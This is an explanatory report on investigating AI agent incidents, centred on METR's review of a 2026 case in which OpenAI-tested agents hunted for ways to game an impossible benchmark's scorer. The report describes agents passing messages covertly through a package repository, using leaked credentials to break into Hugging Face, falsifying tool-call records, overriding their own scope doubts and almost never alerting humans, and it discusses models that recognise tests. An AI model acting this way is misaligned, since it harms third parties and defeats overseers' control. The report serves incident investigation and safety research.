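OpenAI has used resampling to predict how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the new model's release, the team applied the same grader to real conversations with it and compared the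 rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, resampling correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. On the subset where the team could compare the two methods, resampling was right 92% of the time and the tests 54%. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

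For GPT-5.4, the team found no evidence that resampling predicted rates better on average than the simpler method of assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simpler method was closer in 9 of the 20 categories. Resampling was more useful where behaviour had changed substantially, which is also where an operator most needs a warning.

A recorded conversation may not be enough to predict how often a model misbehaves in real use. The largest error was for a form of cheating that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. Resampling predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the source of such errors, they also resampled GPT-5.4 from its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so these errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real service, such as tools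 that depend on outside information. If the environment had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The main experiments excluded conversations from the coding agent Codex, and each test covered only one reply. An agent run contains many steps that depend on tools, so a mismatched environment can change the result at more points.

### Continuing live from a recorded point

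To study later steps, the operator has to restore the environment and let the agent continue. Gonuguntla (2026) did this in *The Replay Gap* with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, choosing points 30% and 70% of the way through each recorded run. For each point, she started a fresh container and repeated the recorded commands up to that point. She then gave the recorded history to either the original model or a different one and let it continue.

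The containers could be restored reliably enough for this purpose. Of 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% ended with the same return code, which indicates whether a command succeeded. A matching code does not prove that everything else matched, as the AppWorld cases show, but it does mean that faulty restoration is unlikely to explain most of the later differences.

The models were two versions of Qwen3, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, both at temperature 0. The last column gives the average share of the recorded later actions that the new run repeated before its first difference:

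| Recorded with | Continued with | Starting point | Runs that diverged | Recorded actions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 30% | 95.5% | 27.3% |
| 4B | 4B | 70% | 90.1% | 62.7% |
| 4B | 14B | 30% | 100% | 3.2% |
| 4B | 14B | 70% | 98.9% | 34.4% |
| 14B | 14B | 30% | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| 14B | 14B | 70% | 50.0% | 85.8% |
| 14B | 4B | 30% | 97.8% | 8.0% |
| 14B | 4B | 70% | 83.3% | 39.4% |

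The rows in which the model stayed the same show that the smaller model usually diverged from its own recording, so the change of model may not explain every difference in the other rows. The two models also ran in different compressed formats, so the table does not show that larger models are generally more repeatable.

After the model was changed at the early point, about three quarters of the runs diverged at the first new action. The recorded tool results are of little use after that, because new requests have no recorded answer and repeated ones may have the wrong answer. For example, if the new agent edits a file before opening it, the log has the file's old contents, and a replay that uses this entry will return them without an error message.

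Gonuguntla also tested whether the result of switching models could be predicted without running anything, by using the new model's own recorded run of the same task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real run was a success. There were only five such cases because the models solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own. The low success rate also limits the finding that none of 359 continuations with the same model changed whether the task was solved, since agents that nearly always fail have little opportunity to change their result.

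Continuing a run from a saved snapshot can work well when the environment is restored accurately. *agent-risk* (2026) tested gates that let an agent try again after a refusal, and found that the rates of harm estimated from these continuations were within 0.015 of those in live runs.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test, even when the operator has restored everything else. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour in an evaluation could then fail to predict its behaviour in use. In that case, a low rate of deletions in the company's replays would be no assurance that deletions are rare in use.

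Recorded requests come from real work, so they are less likely to make a model suspect a test. In the OpenAI study, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in resampled conversations as in real ones, and much less often than in traditional tests. But a recorded history may still contain clues that the model is being tested if someone edits the history or gives it to a different model. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models can distinguish a history they produced from one somebody else inserted.

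During live continuation, the agent may also notice a mismatch with the recording if the company's restored database is called "crm-replay" or the container's clock shows a date three weeks after the last recorded message. The company can keep the original names and set the clock to the time of the incident, while using network rules outside the container to stop the agent from reaching the real database.

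## Investigating an incident that cannot be rerun

Resampling and live continuation both require the model that acted. After a serious incident, the operator may have blocked access to that model or the provider may have retired it, leaving investigators with only the records. This happened in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

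According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but on 8 July some of them began leaving each other messages in a shared package repository. Many had tasks with no valid solution, and they started looking together for a way to trick the benchmark's automated scorer. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, mostly to look for information about the scorer. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. About 1,200 agents had used the repository for messages, and about 700 had joined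 the attack.

### Three visits to OpenAI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the benchmark's role. METR took no payment but used free model access worth about $400,000.

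On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Its staff had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in. It also supplied a copy of the message board. The board's 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files, and together they made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

To find out how much was missing, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team traced only three of those to an agent. A more thorough search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages concerning the attack and traced 25% of them. The transcripts therefore covered only a minority of the attack, even though OpenAI had selected them for their connection to it.

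For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search and supplied the 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. Some of these had been supplied before, and the team now had about 1,300 transcripts in total. The new search required only that an agent had come into contact with the board, whereas a search for known signs of a break-in tends to find what investigators already know about.

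### Tracing 100 messages

The team then repeated its test on the larger collection, with a new random sample of 100 messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

METR concludes that the agents in its collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of that activity. With a sample of 100 messages, the 95% Wilson interval is about 95% to 99.8% for the share whose author is in the collection, and 86% to 97% for the share whose posting is recorded in the transcripts.

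The two shares differ because many transcripts have gaps. Some end too early. In others, a container reset returned the agent to an earlier state and removed the most recent part of its transcript, but left its messages on the board. One agent noticed messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Using a separate method, METR estimated that resets had removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

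The test does not cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the package repository, and METR's searches suggest that other channels carried only a small share.

### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover them within the time and computing power available. The team therefore looked for entries where an agent happened to see the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between from the number of entries. If entry 100 shows 10:00 and entry 140 shows 10:20, this method puts entry 110 at 10:05.

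To check the method, the team hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the team's estimates for these were at most a few minutes off.

The large test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together. Estimates can be off by hours near the start or end of a transcript, or where known times are sparse, and the worst error in the test was about nine hours. The method is accurate enough to show when the agents turned to Hugging Face on 11 July, but not to show which of two agents acted first within the same minute. Estimates would have been unnecessary if the harness had saved the time of every action.

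### Checking and reading the records

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool-call records. As far as METR could tell, the falsifications were all small tests, though it may have missed subtler cases. A hash chain cannot correct false entries, so investigators also need records that the agents cannot write or change.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the package repository, so they could have changed old messages. METR considers this unlikely because it saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never succeed.

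Agents were already using the repository to communicate in June, and on 4 July the traffic they generated caused an outage. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository on 6 July, which erased all the messages on this earlier board. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch, so its report contains little about how the practice developed.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The team searched the whole collection for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and then examined a small number of passages by hand. The agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

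GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and one of its accounts did not make clear that the agent had acted deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

### What the records established

The records are strongest on the sequence of events. The team could follow the attack from the first request for credentials to the loss of access, and could usually identify the agent behind each step. There are still gaps. For example, METR does not know why a large group of agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July.

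The evidence on participation is also good. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. METR calls the research model HPIM. OpenAI calls it Internal Model 1, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

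The transcripts included the models' unedited reasoning, so the team could also study the reasons agents gave. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an automatic classifier found that 97 showed interest in the scorer or its code and 21 in helping other agents. The team did not have time to check these labels carefully. Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. In the whole collection, METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

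One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It gave two reasons, but a logged explanation is not enough to determine whether the agent would have stopped if either had been absent.

### What the records could not establish

The 533 agents read the same messages and influenced one another, so their 90% participation rate does not mean that a new group of agents would join a similar attack nine times out of ten. If the 533 decisions had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about two independent observations under the formula for grouped runs.

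The collection also lacks a comparison group. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which 1,200 used the board, but METR studied only transcripts with some connection to the board or the attack. These transcripts can't show how many other agents had impossible tasks and gave up, or how those agents differed from the ones that looked for a way to cheat.

The records contain evidence of several possible causes, but not enough to establish how much each mattered. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified vulnerability, and METR argues that such tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat. Agents also received requests from other agents, which they may have taken as instructions. One researcher told METR that the models' training had included working with other agents in certain situations. METR had no mandate to investigate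 the training, so it could not determine whether it had encouraged the behaviour.

### The locked model

An investigator with access to the research model could have tested some of these explanations by resampling. For example, the agent that wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" gave two reasons for its decision. To test whether its peers influenced it, the investigator could resample the request that preceded the decision with and without the other agents' messages, as with the wiki page in the migrate.py example. To test the other reason, the investigator could resample the request with an added sentence allowing the agent to give up on an impossible task.

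The team could not reproduce the incident because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model afterwards as a security measure, and had barred even its own researchers from using it.

There were good reasons to restrict access to the model. It had repeatedly got around the limits on its test environment, and anyone who stole it would have a capable hacking tool. Each person and computer with access makes theft or misuse more likely. But investigators can measure how often the model would make the same choice only by running it, and an operator that locks it away indefinitely may have to judge a proposed fix without testing it on the model that failed.

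As long as OpenAI keeps the key, the software and the settings, it could decrypt the encrypted model and restore it on isolated machines for a limited set of tests. Resampling is much safer than letting agents run again, because the model only has to return text and needs no tools or network connection. Each session could require approval from two people, and investigators could submit their requests in advance and receive the outputs afterwards. Some risk would remain, because the machines must decrypt the model to run it.

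GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, and the collection included 122 of its transcripts from the board. Resampling it could have shown how a released model responds to the same messages, but METR's report describes no such test. The results would not have applied to the research model, which was responsible for most of the attack.

Even full access would not have allowed an exact rerun. That would require more than a thousand interacting agents, a package repository with the same flaws and a realistic substitute for Hugging Face's servers. A small difference early on could also lead the agents to a very different outcome. Tests of single decisions are more practical, but the team could no longer run them once OpenAI locked the model.

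### What investigators ask for

In July 2026, before its work at OpenAI began, METR published a list of what an independent investigation should cover. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the questions. The table compares them with the investigation that followed and adds the main evidence each would require:

| Question | Investigation at OpenAI | Main evidence required |
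|---|---|---|
| Which models were involved, and under what conditions? | Answered, with some details redacted | Model names, prompts, settings |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Answered from the models' written reasoning | Complete transcripts |
| Did agents try to deceive people? | A few weak cases found | Transcripts and independent logs |
| Did copies of the model work together? | Answered in detail | Transcripts and the message board |
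| What safeguards were active? | Mentioned briefly; their effectiveness was out of scope | Security settings and alerts |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope | The model itself |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? | Out of scope | Training records and earlier versions of the model |
| Would the planned fixes address the causes? | Out of scope | The model, before and after each fix |

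The team could answer most of the questions that depended on transcripts, but the agreement did not cover questions that required access to the model or its training history. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can provide basic facts sooner, which is roughly what happened here.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the causes of an incident into three groups: system factors, such as training data; factors in the system's surroundings, such as planted instructions; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. They recommend that developers and deployers retain activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools, so that investigators can request them. The team at OpenAI had nearly complete activity logs for the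 week of the attack, but had no access to the main model and could not publish some of what it learned about that model's training.

### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI published its own findings, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August, the same day as METR. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and METR's is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report also examines why the company's safeguards failed and how to prevent another incident, both of which were outside METR's remit. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

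*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a review on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's report contains almost none of the models' own words. A reader who has only a company's summary cannot judge whether an agent misunderstood its task or knowingly ignored the limits. METR quotes the reasoning directly, but OpenAI restricted it to 30 unaltered excerpts, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts.

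OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed details about how the research model was trained and used, among other things. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, though METR had agreed in advance that it could describe the terms of its access.

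A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, LessWrong's version of the METR report, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter called for editorial independence and the same access as the US National Transportation Safety Board has in a plane crash investigation, and suggested that legislation might have to require it.

The complaint about scope has merit. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that its own infrastructure remained compromised after 13 July. Both facts bear on how the behaviour arose and how far it went, and both fell outside the agreed period. However, OpenAI twice invited METR back and gave it much broader data than it had at first, which allowed the team to correct and expand its findings.

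METR also depends on companies choosing to give it access. It says the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would face less of this pressure.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR has since begun a similar inquiry at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to company systems during security tests. Anthropic found the first three by reviewing 141,006 test sessions. As at OpenAI, the first collection of records was incomplete, and Anthropic later found the fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of sessions that the review had missed.

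Anthropic's terms are broader than OpenAI's in some respects. Anthropic said METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement, announced on 9 September, runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

No findings from this inquiry had appeared by early November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. METR says in the report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If the incident inquiry has similar publication terms, broad access may still leave outside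 readers with little to check.

### What to preserve in the first hours

The operator should first stop the harm by cutting the agents' network access and revoking any exposed credentials. Where possible, it should then pause the containers and not delete them, because a restart or cleanup can destroy evidence. The following list starts with what is likely to disappear soonest:

1. Suspend automatic deletion of logs, containers, caches and old model versions, and ask outside providers in writing to do the same.
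2. Save the state of running containers, including the writable layer, memory and background processes.
3. Copy every shared service the agents could write to before cleaning or replacing it. This includes package caches, databases and wikis as well as chat systems.
4. Export the complete transcripts of all runs from the period, including those that seem uninvolved, with full requests, raw outputs, any available reasoning and the exact time of each action.
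5. Collect logs from outside the containers, such as network, database and approval records, and ask affected companies to keep theirs. Store copies and their hashes where neither the agents nor their credentials can reach them.
6. Start a record of the response itself, noting who stopped, changed or deleted what, and when. Otherwise investigators may be unable to tell whether an agent stopped by itself or somebody shut it down.
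7. Keep the manifest and everything it refers to, including the image, harness, tool definitions, task files and scoring code, along with the agent's saved memories.
8. Secure the exact model together with its inference software and settings. Decide who holds the encryption key and under what conditions investigators may run tests. If a provider hosts the model, ask it to keep that version available.
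9. If the operator also trained the model, keep the training records and earlier versions, which may show when the behaviour first appeared.
10. Before giving investigators a selection of the records, draw a random sample of events from an independent log and check how many of them the selection contains.
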